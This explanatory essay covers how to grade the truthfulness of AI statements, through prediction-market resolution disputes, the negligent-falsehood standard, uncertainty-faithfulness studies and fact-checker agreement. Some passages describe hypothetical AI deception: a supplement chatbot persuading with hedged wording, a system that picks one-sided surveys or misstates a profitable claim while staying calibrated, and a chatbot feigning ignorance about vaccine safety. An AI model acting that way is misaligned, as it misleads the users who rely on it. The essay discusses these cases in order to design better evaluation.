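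These criteria are much easier to apply than the word "general", but they don't mean the same thing. The Winograd questions were supposed to require understanding. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, programs that relied on statistics from large collections of text did far better on them than anyone had expected. A model trained specially for the four tests would also qualify, even if it did nothing else well. But a system that could do most office work would not qualify until somebody showed it exploring those 24 rooms, or its developers credibly stated that it could.

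In October 2025 the forecasters' estimate was 17 October 2027. By late July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, even though AI systems had improved a great deal. Perhaps forecasters doubted that anyone would soon run all four tests. A chatbot that reports the estimate as "forecasters expect general AI in 2028" leaves out the criteria, and a grader should mark the statement incomplete at best. The words "weakly general" in the present title at least signal that the tests set a low bar.

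Metaculus has a companion question with harder tests. Users of Manifold, a site for betting with play money, have bet on whether those tests are still too easy. The outcome of Manifold's question, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that passes them AGI, so traders have to predict the creator's opinion as well as the technology.

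### Predicting the ruling

To some extent, every forecaster whose score depends on a resolver is in the same position as those traders. The probability that a question resolves "yes" is:

P(event) × P("yes" ruling if it happens) + P(no event) × P("yes" ruling if it doesn't)

If an event has a 70% chance of happening and the resolver makes mistakes 5% of the time either way, the probability of a "yes" ruling is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. This is close enough to 70% that the forecaster can mostly ignore the resolver. But if the event turns out to be a borderline case, the ruling may be the only thing left to predict, and a proper score then rewards forecasters for reporting how likely they really think each ruling is.

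On Polymarket, people bet cryptocurrency on yes-or-no questions, and others often read the prices as probabilities. One market was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Its rules, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, required an authentic photograph or video from between 22 May and 30 June. They gave "a consensus of credible reporting" as the basis for deciding the outcome, but did not define a suit.

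On 24 June Zelensky attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be cut from the same fabric but had a less traditional shape than a Western business suit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* notes that the BBC called it a black suit. The menswear writer Derek Guy called it "both a suit and not a suit", according to Digital Money Box's *Zelenskyy Suit Controversy Ends in “No” on Polymarket, Traders Cry Foul*. People often describe borderline cases this way.

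Language also made the question harder to settle. Zelensky had said earlier that he would wear a *kostium* after the war, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* explains that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit. The guide also describes the market as essentially a bet on peace. If some traders meant it that way, the criteria did not match what they were betting on, since he wore the disputed outfit while the war continued.

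Under Polymarket's rules, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. After a second dispute, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the question, and those with more tokens have more votes. They can answer "yes", "no", "unknown" or "too early", as 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution* explains.

The suit question went to three votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that more than 92% of the voting power supported "no suit yet" in each of the first two. In the third, 93.25% supported "no suit", 5.44% supported "yes", and 0.02% supported "unknown / 50-50". The market closed as "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

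The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* points out that the token holders had a precedent, having ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. The written rules support the losing side better than the vote suggests, since they referred to credible reporting and several outlets had called the outfit a suit. According to Struct, an earlier market used the images themselves as its source, so what the BBC called the outfit would not have mattered under that rule.

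A grader should give no verdict on "Zelensky wore a suit in June 2025" unless the speaker defines "suit". She can mark "Polymarket resolved the question as 'no'" true. If a chatbot took a market price of 5% from after the NATO event and reported it as the chance that he had worn a suit, she should mark that wrong, because by then the price mainly reflected how traders expected the market to be resolved.

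### Who the judges are

Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one dispute in five over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest holders usually controlled more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket said only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote.

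One voter, who admitted betting on questions he was helping to decide, argued that people without a stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute. That may be a reason to pay judges for their time, but it doesn't justify letting them profit from a particular answer.

UMA also fines voters who end up in the minority, which it says pushes them towards the correct outcome. It does if each voter expects the others to vote for what is true. But a voter who thinks the outfit was a suit, and expects most others to vote "no", expects to lose money by voting "yes". So the voters are predicting the ruling too, and a 93% majority may show only that they expected the same result.

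The investigation describes a dispute over a bet on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel made a truce with the Lebanese government, and token holders with 87% of the votes decided that it covered Hezbollah. One trader lost $567 because he had read the rules as requiring a deal with Hezbollah itself.

In June 2026, Polymarket bettors disagreed about whether a memorandum the United States and Iran had signed to end hostilities counted as a "permanent" peace, which the contract required. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) explains that an interim agreement might not count. The market closed as "yes". *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (NEWSru.co.il) reports the losing bettors' objection that the memorandum only committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

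A third dispute that year was over whether a sale counted if it was disclosed after the deadline. Polymarket asked whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any of it by 31 May. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Traders disputed two proposals to resolve the market as "no", which sent it to a final review. Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. Frances's *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* reports complaints that the note appeared after most of the trading.

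A market can reasonably be based on whether a sale will become public by a certain date, but the rules should make that clear before people bet. Metaculus resolves questions about when something will happen by the date of the event, even if the evidence arrives later. A grader should count "Strategy sold bitcoin in May 2026" as true, whatever the token holders decide.

### What to do with a disputed outcome

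Suppose one forecaster gave the suit a 90% chance of a "yes" ruling and another gave it 20%. Their Brier scores depend on how the resolver handles the dispute.

| Resolution | Forecaster who said 90% | Forecaster who said 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| No | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Half | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Annulled | No score | No score |

Annulling a badly written question avoids blaming either forecaster for it. Metaculus uses two labels for questions it will not score. "Annulled" means the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to treat them, and "Ambiguous" means nobody can establish the facts. The second label is confusing because it covers missing evidence rather than words with two meanings.

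Annulment can also distort forecasts. Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve as "no". If a question can end only in "yes" or annulment, a forecaster can safely say 99% even when the event is very unlikely, because her forecast is scored only if it happens.

Users in the Manifold discussion *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* suggest resolving to a percentage as a compromise. This suits a borderline case better than "yes" or "no", but it mixes degrees of truth with probabilities. Someone who said 50% because she knew nothing about Zelensky's clothes would get a perfect Brier score of 0 if the market resolved to 50%.

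A panel can deal with cases nobody foresaw. Metaculus appoints Resolution Councils of one or more people for questions it considers especially important. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and an arbiter had to decide. Forecasters can anticipate how a panel will judge only if they know who its members are before they forecast. The members should have no money on the result.

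Writing better criteria in advance reduces the need for all of this, but a commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that many people would not bother to ask questions if every site demanded as much precision as Metaculus. Question writers also can't foresee everything, so good criteria include a rule for what happens if a source disappears or proves unreliable. In one of Protos's examples, a Polymarket question relied on a website that tracked spending cuts by the US Department of Government Efficiency. The site showed enough cuts for a "yes", but Protos says its figures came from false claims by the department, so the resolver had to choose between the named source and the facts.

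Metaculus is most willing to clarify an unclear question soon after it opens, while forecasters can still easily adjust their forecasts. For an AI system's forecasts, a grader could write the criteria first and name a panel to decide cases the criteria don't cover. The grader would annul a question only if the panel found two reasonable readings with opposite results.

### Questions and rulings by machine

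Testing AI forecasters takes so many questions that researchers have started to automate both writing the questions and deciding how they came out. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents search the web and draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rejected any question that did not get the top rating for clarity. Together with checks for quality and duplicates, this left 1,499 questions. Human forecasters reviewed 149 of these and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

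Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and a fourth, running Opus 4.5, stepped in when they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 of the results and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

They also estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% at Metaculus, and conclude that their system matches or exceeds human authors. The evidence that it exceeds them is weak, because the interval around their estimate (1.1% to 8.4%) includes the Metaculus figure. Their questions also covered less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

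The agents rarely annulled questions. Without Opus 4.5, the three Gemini agents would have given a "yes" or "no" to all 1,499. The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The agents resolved it incorrectly because they took a lack of search results as evidence that it had not, instead of checking the list itself. Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, so any misreading it made in both roles would have improved its score.

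Language models' error rates in resolving questions depend heavily on the subject. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a study by Chainlink Labs in which models resolved 99.7% of Polymarket's sports questions correctly. They did worse on questions about which of two announcements came first, and they could not reliably count how often Donald Trump said "steel mill" at a rally, which required transcribing a video.

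Researchers often remove disputed questions before scoring forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares the errors of three language models with those of human forecasters, kept only Metaculus questions with a clear "yes" or "no" and at least 20 forecasters, 568 in all. The exclusion is reasonable because a Brier score can't be calculated without an outcome. But a model could do well on these questions and still be poor at noticing that a word like "suit" or "permanent" will cause a dispute. Researchers could test this by keeping the annulled questions and asking models, before the outcomes are known, which questions will end in a dispute.

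## Questions the evidence does not settle

A grader can eventually score most forecasts against an outcome, but may never have one for the question of whether minimum wage laws reduce employment. Evans and colleagues propose a standard that a grader can apply without waiting for economists to agree. Under this standard, the grader penalises a system only for negligent falsehoods, which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such.

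This standard is a weakened form of a simpler one, "never state a falsehood." The simpler rule can be applied only if somebody knows which statements are false, and under it a system would be punished for a false statement that all the available evidence supported.

### The two tests

The grader judges how likely a statement is to be false using everything known when she grades it, including evidence that turned up after the system made the statement. The acceptable risk of error depends on the subject and on how confident the system sounded. If a chatbot tells a walker that a mushroom is safe to eat, a 10% chance of error is far too high, but the same chance might be fine in a guess about who painted a picture. Evans and colleagues add that even a statement more than 50% likely to be true could be unacceptable if the system sounded much surer than it should have been.

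To judge feasibility, the grader considers what information the system could easily have obtained when it made the statement, and what its developer or owner should reasonably have given it. A shop that withholds news of a safety recall from its sales chatbot is as responsible for the chatbot's false assurances as it would be if the chatbot had had that information.

She asks what other systems could have recognised and ignores how capable the particular system is. Otherwise a company could avoid penalties by using a system that is weak, or merely seems weak. Evans and colleagues suggest two ways of finding out what other systems could have recognised.

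One way to judge whether a claim was negligent is to put similar systems in the same situation. For example, an AI system that sells hats might claim that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim was negligent if almost all other sales systems would give a more truthful answer about the hats or say "I don't know". This test doesn't work if there are no similar systems, or if all of them have the same incentive to exaggerate.

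The other is to use the benchmark mentioned earlier, a group of AI systems trained to predict the evaluators' accuracy scores. Evans and colleagues want the group to include many kinds of system, with limits on computing resources to make the comparison fair. A statement fails only if both scores fall below a threshold. The table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| Statement | Evaluators | Benchmark | Verdict |
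|---|---|---|---|
| The hats block almost all ultraviolet light. | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negligent |
| A drug is safe. (A later trial finds a serious side effect.) | 0.1 | 0.8 | Probably false, but not negligent |
| A patient has a rare disease. (Most systems would have missed it, but tests confirm it.) | 0.9 | 0.2 | Not negligent |

The third row matters because a system shouldn't lose marks for a correct claim that other systems would have got wrong. The drawback of the second row is that if every system of the period has learned the same popular misconception, the benchmark will score it highly and won't penalize any system for repeating it. The standard becomes stricter only when someone updates the benchmark with better systems or raises the threshold.

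Evans and colleagues make an exception for probabilities. Suppose a system gives a river a 60% chance of flooding, while the evaluators' best estimate is 80% and the benchmark's is 40%. The system's figure may be too low, but the grader shouldn't call it negligent, because it lies between the other two and so is more accurate than the benchmark's by the evaluators' estimate. As worded, the exception wouldn't cover a forecast of 90%, which is even closer to the evaluators' estimate but outside the range. A grader could reasonably extend it to any probability closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark's is.

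### Applying the standard to the minimum wage

When evaluators can't settle a question, Evans and colleagues suggest grading the confidence of the answer. They would call "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" negligent, but would allow a system to say that such laws "do not seem to substantially reduce employment" in most places, if it adds that many people interpret the evidence differently.

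A grader who follows this rule should also mark "Minimum wage laws destroy jobs" as negligent when a chatbot states it flatly. "Negligent" here means that the system claimed to know something nobody had established, not that the claim is false. One of the two flat statements may well be true, so a score sheet should record "negligent" and "false" separately.

Many related facts are easy to check. A chatbot can report every survey of economists' views on the minimum wage, or summarise the main arguments, and a grader can compare its report with the sources. Evans and colleagues compare a system that made only checkable statements to a knowledgeable journalist whom each user could question in person. Such a system could still mislead users by choosing only the surveys that favour one side. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask it follow-up questions, such as whether they would change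 their minds after researching the topic for a day. They call this truthfulness amplification, because it uses a system's reliability on answerable questions to check its answers to harder ones.

The rule for tentative statements is deliberately lenient. Evans and colleagues would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They want systems to be able to challenge a mistaken consensus, and evaluators cannot tell in advance which unpopular views will turn out to be right.

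### Probabilities and tentative claims

A claim can include a probability without being tentative. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that says it has "considered all relevant evidence" and concludes that God is "exactly 72% likely to exist". The system is unsure whether God exists but presents its estimate as certain. This implies that new evidence would hardly change the estimate, so the listener has little reason to look elsewhere. A grader can mark the claim as negligent without deciding whether 72% is too high or too low.

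A tentative claim encourages the listener to check other sources. It can be made without a number, as in "I lean towards thinking this increase would eliminate some jobs, but another good study could change my mind," or with one, as in "About 65%, but I wouldn't rely on that figure." The grader could test such a claim by giving the system another study and seeing how far its estimate moves. If one ordinary study moves it from 65% to 40%, an unqualified "65%" would have left out how easily the estimate could change.

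Checking a system's probabilities as a group, as graders do with forecasts, can miss misleading ones. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that gives a 90% probability to nine statements that are clearly true and one that is clearly false. Nine in ten are true, so its calibration is perfect. But it has slightly understated the nine truths and badly overstated the falsehood, which it may have chosen because it was profitable. The negligence test would catch this because it applies to each statement separately.

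### Caveats and misleading caution

If tentative statements are safe, developers may add caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues compare this to the long terms of service that nearly all customers ignore, except that users would see the caveats many times a day. They expect the market to limit the problem, because users will find constant caveats irritating. An unqualified claim is also more useful under their standard, since it has to be closer to the truth to pass.

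A critic of the paper pointed out in an online discussion that users might install software that removes the caveats. A claim that passed because of its cautious wording would then reach the user as a flat assertion. Users may also learn to discount the caveats themselves. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time when it states "very low confidence", regular users will learn to take those words to mean about 80%.

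The same critic challenged the assumption that expressing less confidence always makes a statement safer. Suppose a user asks a system with extensive medical information whether a common vaccine is safe, and it replies that it has no idea, even though the consensus is that the vaccine is safe. The user may well conclude that something is wrong with the vaccine. The reply contains no false statement about vaccines, but it misrepresents the system if the system can answer correctly. A grader should therefore be ready to penalise a system for expressing too little confidence on a settled question.

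Skilled persuasion is harder to deal with. A chatbot selling supplements might write, "Most doctors disagree, and I could be wrong, but I keep thinking about how much better people like you have felt." Evans and colleagues concede that cautious wording may not protect some users, and suggest requiring systems to state the consensus whenever they contradict it. This chatbot states the consensus and may still make the sale. A user could ask whether a fair-minded third party would find the message misleading, but a system with enough information about its users could send such messages only to people who never ask.

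People also disagree about which questions are controversial. A commenter observed that partisans may see the other side's disagreement as bad faith, and so reject even a carefully qualified version of its view. As a partial test, Evans and colleagues suggest treating a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer. This works well for the shape of the Earth but less well for the minimum wage, where each side may doubt that the other has investigated thoroughly. In such a case, a grader would need to say whose opinions she counted and why.

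### When the evaluators are wrong

Another commenter imagined people in the sixteenth century using these methods and ending up with an AI system that recommended leeches for a fever. The evaluators would have marked the treatment true, and so would a benchmark trained to predict their scores. The commenter concluded that the standard really enforces what the majority accepts.

Even when most physicians recommended leeches, the standard would have allowed a system to say, "Most physicians recommend leeches, but I doubt that they help." Evans and colleagues also want evaluators to treat many verdicts as provisional, re-examine them without waiting for a new complaint, rely on evidence more than precedent, and cancel penalties if a condemned statement proves true. These measures would help a dissenting system stay in use, but the patient still wouldn't have known which advice to follow. To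 find out, the evaluators would have needed to compare patients who had leeches with patients who didn't.

Evaluators can also misjudge claims that draw on knowledge they lack. Penalising every claim they can't verify would deprive users of that knowledge, but accepting such claims would let the system lie without penalty. Evans and colleagues thought in 2021 that this was not yet a problem, because a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost any question, but that is much less safe to assume now.

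Sometimes checking an answer is easier than finding it. Scientists can run an experiment to test a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system. No comparable experiment exists for claims about the minimum wage. For claims that people can't check without help, Evans and colleagues suggest using trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones, or certifying the way developers trained a system. Both proposals depend on methods that researchers had not yet worked out. A system that learns to be truthful where people can check it may not remain truthful elsewhere.

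### Political capture

A government or company may also want the evaluators to be wrong. Evans and colleagues describe a scenario in which officials appoint judges who share their politics, and the judges' rulings become precedents. Later evaluators use AI systems that the first judges certified as truthful, so the bias outlasts the people who introduced it. Ambiguous evidence makes this easier but isn't necessary, since powerful groups have wanted a different verdict even on evolution, where the evidence is clear.

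Several independent evaluators would be harder to control than one, but it would be more likely that somebody controls at least one of them. Evans and colleagues also consider decentralised models such as Wikipedia and prediction markets. In the discussion of the paper, one reader objected that prediction markets do well only on questions whose answers become known fairly quickly. Another thought that most influential bodies were already captured to some extent, and that official certificates might lead people to trust a biased system more than an uncertified one.

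A co-author replied that capture is a matter of degree, which researchers could measure by counting biased answers, and that many questions people would ask AI systems don't depend much on controversial politics. The first critic still worried that a system trained on politically biased verdicts may learn to give politically favored answers instead of true ones, which could affect its answers on other subjects. Neither side had measurements. Allowing properly qualified dissent limits the damage whichever side is right, and Evans and colleagues would treat it as a warning sign if an opinion were banned no matter how many caveats came with it.

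### Whether models sound as sure as they are

The rule for disputed questions works best if cautious wording reflects real uncertainty in the system. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured whether it does:

1. The model answers a factual question.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times. Its confidence is the share of those answers that don't contradict the original one.
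3. Another model rates how decisive the original answer sounds, from 0 to 1.
4. The faithfulness of the answer is 1 minus the gap between confidence and decisiveness.

If half of the 20 answers contradict the original, the model's confidence is 0.5. The unhedged answer "He was born in 1958" then has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.5. If the model had written "He may have been born in 1958" and the judge had rated its decisiveness 0.5, its faithfulness would have been 1. Yona and colleagues then averaged faithfulness across levels of confidence, so that a model couldn't score well just because its confidence was high on most answers. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence averages about 0.5.

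The tested models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and first Gemini generations, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. Their answers were decisive whether their confidence was high or low. When the prompt told them to hedge if uncertain, the best model scored 0.70 on one set of questions but only 0.59 on another. The models added hedges, but often to high-confidence answers.

Models were no better at expressing uncertainty in long answers. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, now old, for paragraphs about people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. It counted a fact as unknown to a model if the model had failed to supply it in five separate attempts. Although the prompt asked the models to express any uncertainty, they did so for only 1% to 6% of the facts they didn't know. And of the facts Claude 3.5 Sonnet did express uncertainty about, only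 8% were ones it didn't know.

Training can improve this considerably. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions, measured how well the answers agreed, and added a matching phrase to each, such as "likely" for a confidence of 0.6 or "unlikely" for 0.25. After training on these sentences, three small open models scored between 0.71 and 0.79, up from 0.52 or 0.53. The model they tested most fully kept nearly all of its gain on two other sets of questions and lost at most 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

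The trained models sometimes gave strange answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. That accurately conveys the model's low confidence, but "I don't know" would be more useful to a user.

Leading models have not closed the gap and typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). The top of that range may be better than it looks. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that the usual calculation assigns 0.5 to any confidence level that a model never has. With ten equal levels, a model whose confidence never falls below 0.6 and whose wording always matches it perfectly would score only 0.7, because it gets 1 on four levels and 0.5 on the other six. The paper proposes averaging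 over only the levels that each model uses. Its corrected scores rank the methods it compares in the same order, so the flaw affects the size of the scores more than the comparisons.

A system's wording can faithfully reflect its confidence and still be wrong, just as an honest system can repeat a misconception it believes. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes this faithfulness from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the facts.

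Yona and colleagues chose questions with a single correct answer, where disagreement among a model's own answers is a reasonable sign of ignorance. On a disputed question such as the minimum wage, a model might give the same side's view 20 times out of 20 because its training favoured that side. Its confidence would then be 1, and an unhedged answer would be perfectly faithful to that confidence but still negligent about the evidence. A grader therefore has to compare the answer's wording with the evidence, and can use the faithfulness score only to check whether the model's hedges match its confidence.

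### Grading how the system reached its answer

When nobody can check the conclusion, a grader can look at the reasoning instead. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, illustrates why with an imaginary chatbot in 1543. A user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The chatbot, trained on church texts, answers "no" because the idea contradicts the Pope. That answer is honest, and the evaluators of the time would have accepted it. A truth-seeking chatbot would have noticed that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's opinion.

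The study defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own learned beliefs through reasoning. A fuller definition would also cover when a model should do this, but such a definition is hard to turn into a test. The study therefore lists seven ways a model can fail at truth-seeking and proposes a measure for each.

| Failure | How the study measures it |
|---|---|
| Hiding confusion behind technical detail | A language model judges the answer after a debate |
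| Avoiding conclusions that might offend | The same |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's starting belief predicts which way it will change its mind |
| Giving in to the user's opinion while reasoning | Whether the model leaves out opposing points after the user supports a false answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the first model's other answers |
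| Claims too vague to test | Whether an answer helps another model to predict facts found elsewhere |

The measure of confirmation bias is the most useful for disputed questions, because it needs no correct answers. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a minimum wage increase will reduce employment before it reasons about the evidence. If an observer can predict that it will usually end up more confident, the model is making a mistake, since it should have started with a higher figure. An unbiased reasoner's confidence may rise or fall, but nobody should be able to predict which from its starting confidence alone. Models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

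The evidence for the other measures is mixed. The debating judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings on difficult conceptual questions, but they might become less reliable if developers trained models to get high ratings from it. The consistency measure matched models' rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but people may vote for an answer because they like it rather than because it is true. A system's beliefs can also be consistent but wrong, as the church chatbot's were. The measure of vagueness failed, because different predicting models gave conflicting results and the scores had no correlation with the LMArena rankings. Graders still need a way to detect vagueness, since a system may be able to avoid penalties on a disputed question by being vague.

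Improving one aspect rarely improved the others. In the study, training models on one measure was useless or harmful for a different measure about half the time. Instructions that improved models' forecasting did not tend to improve their reviews of papers. These results "shouldn't be seen as conclusive", according to the study, and they give little support for combining the measures into a single truth-seeking score.

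One training method carried over well to other subjects and measures. The researchers listed the considerations in arguments written by people, then rewarded a model for the share of them that it mentioned. They did not penalize the model for adding its own points or reaching a different conclusion. A grader could use a similar list for the minimum wage, covering lost jobs, higher prices and employers' power to hold wages down. Two chatbots that reached opposite conclusions could both get full marks, and so could one that listed every consideration but weighed them badly. The study found that the training mainly helped models think of more considerations and did not obviously improve their judgment.

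## How far human and automated checkers agree

Two graders who consider the same evidence may still rate a claim differently. Professional fact-checkers have the longest public record of such disagreement, because several organisations have rated politicians' statements for years and sometimes rate the same statement.

### Graded scales

The Washington Post's Fact Checker column gave between one and four "Pinocchios", with more for worse falsehoods. PolitiFact has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. It defines a Half True statement as one that is partly accurate but leaves out important details, and a Mostly False statement as one that has some truth in it but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. A rater therefore has to decide whether an omitted fact is important or critical, and two careful people could easily decide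 differently.

In *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared the ratings of PolitiFact and the Fact Checker. The two rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated Half True or Mostly False.

Sian Lee and colleagues found closer agreement in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023). They compared 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, a site known for investigating rumours, had checked. After they adjusted for minor rating differences, the two sites' verdicts conflicted on only one claim.

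Much of the difference between the two results comes from the adjustment by Lee and colleagues, which set aside the small differences in ratings that interested Lim. Suppose two organisations rate ten statements, and their ratings are identical for six and neighbouring for the other four. They agree on 60% of the statements if only identical ratings count as agreement, and on all of them if neighbouring ratings also count.

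The choice of claims probably matters too. Lim studied politicians' statements, which often mix truth and exaggeration, whereas a rumour that spreads widely enough for both Snopes and PolitiFact to investigate is more likely to be plainly false. The two studies are therefore compatible. Fact-checkers seldom contradict each other outright, but a Half True rating from one organisation is poor evidence of how another would rate the same claim.

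### Whether the claims were checkable at all

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argue that many of the statements fact-checkers rate are not checkable facts. Some are predictions, and others claim that one thing caused another. If a politician says "My tax cut created a million jobs", official statistics can confirm the number of jobs but not that the tax cut created them. Uscinski and Butler also object to how fact-checkers select statements and divide or combine the facts in them.

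In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), Michelle Amazeen replied to Uscinski and Butler, pointing out that they had drawn examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or by a consistent method, and had not measured how common some of the faults they described were. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent.

Her reply weakens the general charge against fact-checking, but agreement between fact-checkers can't show that a claim was checkable. Two organisations could agree that the tax cut created the jobs because both relied on the same economist. Uscinski and Butler's complaint is strongest against single ratings of causal claims and predictions, and much weaker against checks of quotations, dates and official figures.

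### Agreement beyond chance

A percentage of agreement can look impressive even if the graders have little in common, because two people who mark nearly everything true will agree most of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 80 of 100 claims true. They agree that 70 are true and 10 are false, and disagree about the other 20, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If each had assigned the same numbers of "true" and "false" verdicts at random, both would mark a given claim true with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and false with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

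A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In every row of the table, the graders agree on 80 out of 100 claims.

| Claims each grader marks true | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

In the last row, each grader rejects ten claims, but they never reject the same one. This is the most serious failure if their job is to catch false claims. Kappa can be low simply because false claims are rare, so a reader also needs the percentage agreement. Researchers often call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those above 0.80 "almost perfect", but these labels are only a convention.

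### Agreement on claims from AI systems

How much people agree about an AI system's claims depends heavily on the task. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) set the easiest one in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Three professional annotators labelled each of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misinformation in Japan. Two other people then relabelled 50 of the claims while able to see the passage that had determined each original label.

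*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) had two of its researchers judge whether web search results supported each of 300 claims. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) recruited two people in each of five fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to judge 958 claims against a survey article and web extracts. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had experienced fact-checkers look up about 300 claims from chatbots' answers about the news. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators whether a computer-written sentence, such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage", fairly described a call to a customer service centre.

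| Study | Task | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niwa and colleagues | Compare a claim with the deciding passage | 94% | Not given |
| Amatya and colleagues | Compare a claim with search results | 78% | 0.50 |
| Wilde and colleagues | Look up a claim about the news | Not given | 0.39 |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | Judge a scientific claim | 72% | 0.30 |
| Shin and colleagues | Judge an interpretation, no guidelines | Not given | 0.28 |
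| Shin and colleagues | The same, with guidelines | Not given | 0.58 |
| Shin and colleagues | The same, without the ambiguous claims | Not given | 0.82 |

The figure for the news claims is Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of graders. The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different claims, with different proportions of false ones.

The 94% agreement shows that people read a given passage in much the same way, but not that they would have found the same passage, which is often the harder part of checking a claim. Because the figure comes from only 50 claims, the rate for all 1,913 could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

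Graders often disagree about how strictly to read a claim rather than about the facts. The fact-checkers in Wilde and colleagues' study recorded their reasoning, and most of their disagreements were of this kind. For example, two experts checking the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem can find the same speeches and still differ over whether they amount to "most states". Agreement also depends partly on how completely the grading rules are written down. The same project got much better agreement, 0.72, on whether an answer was politically neutral, although neutrality sounds more subjective than truth. For neutrality, the experts followed a flowchart with explicit rules for each type of question.

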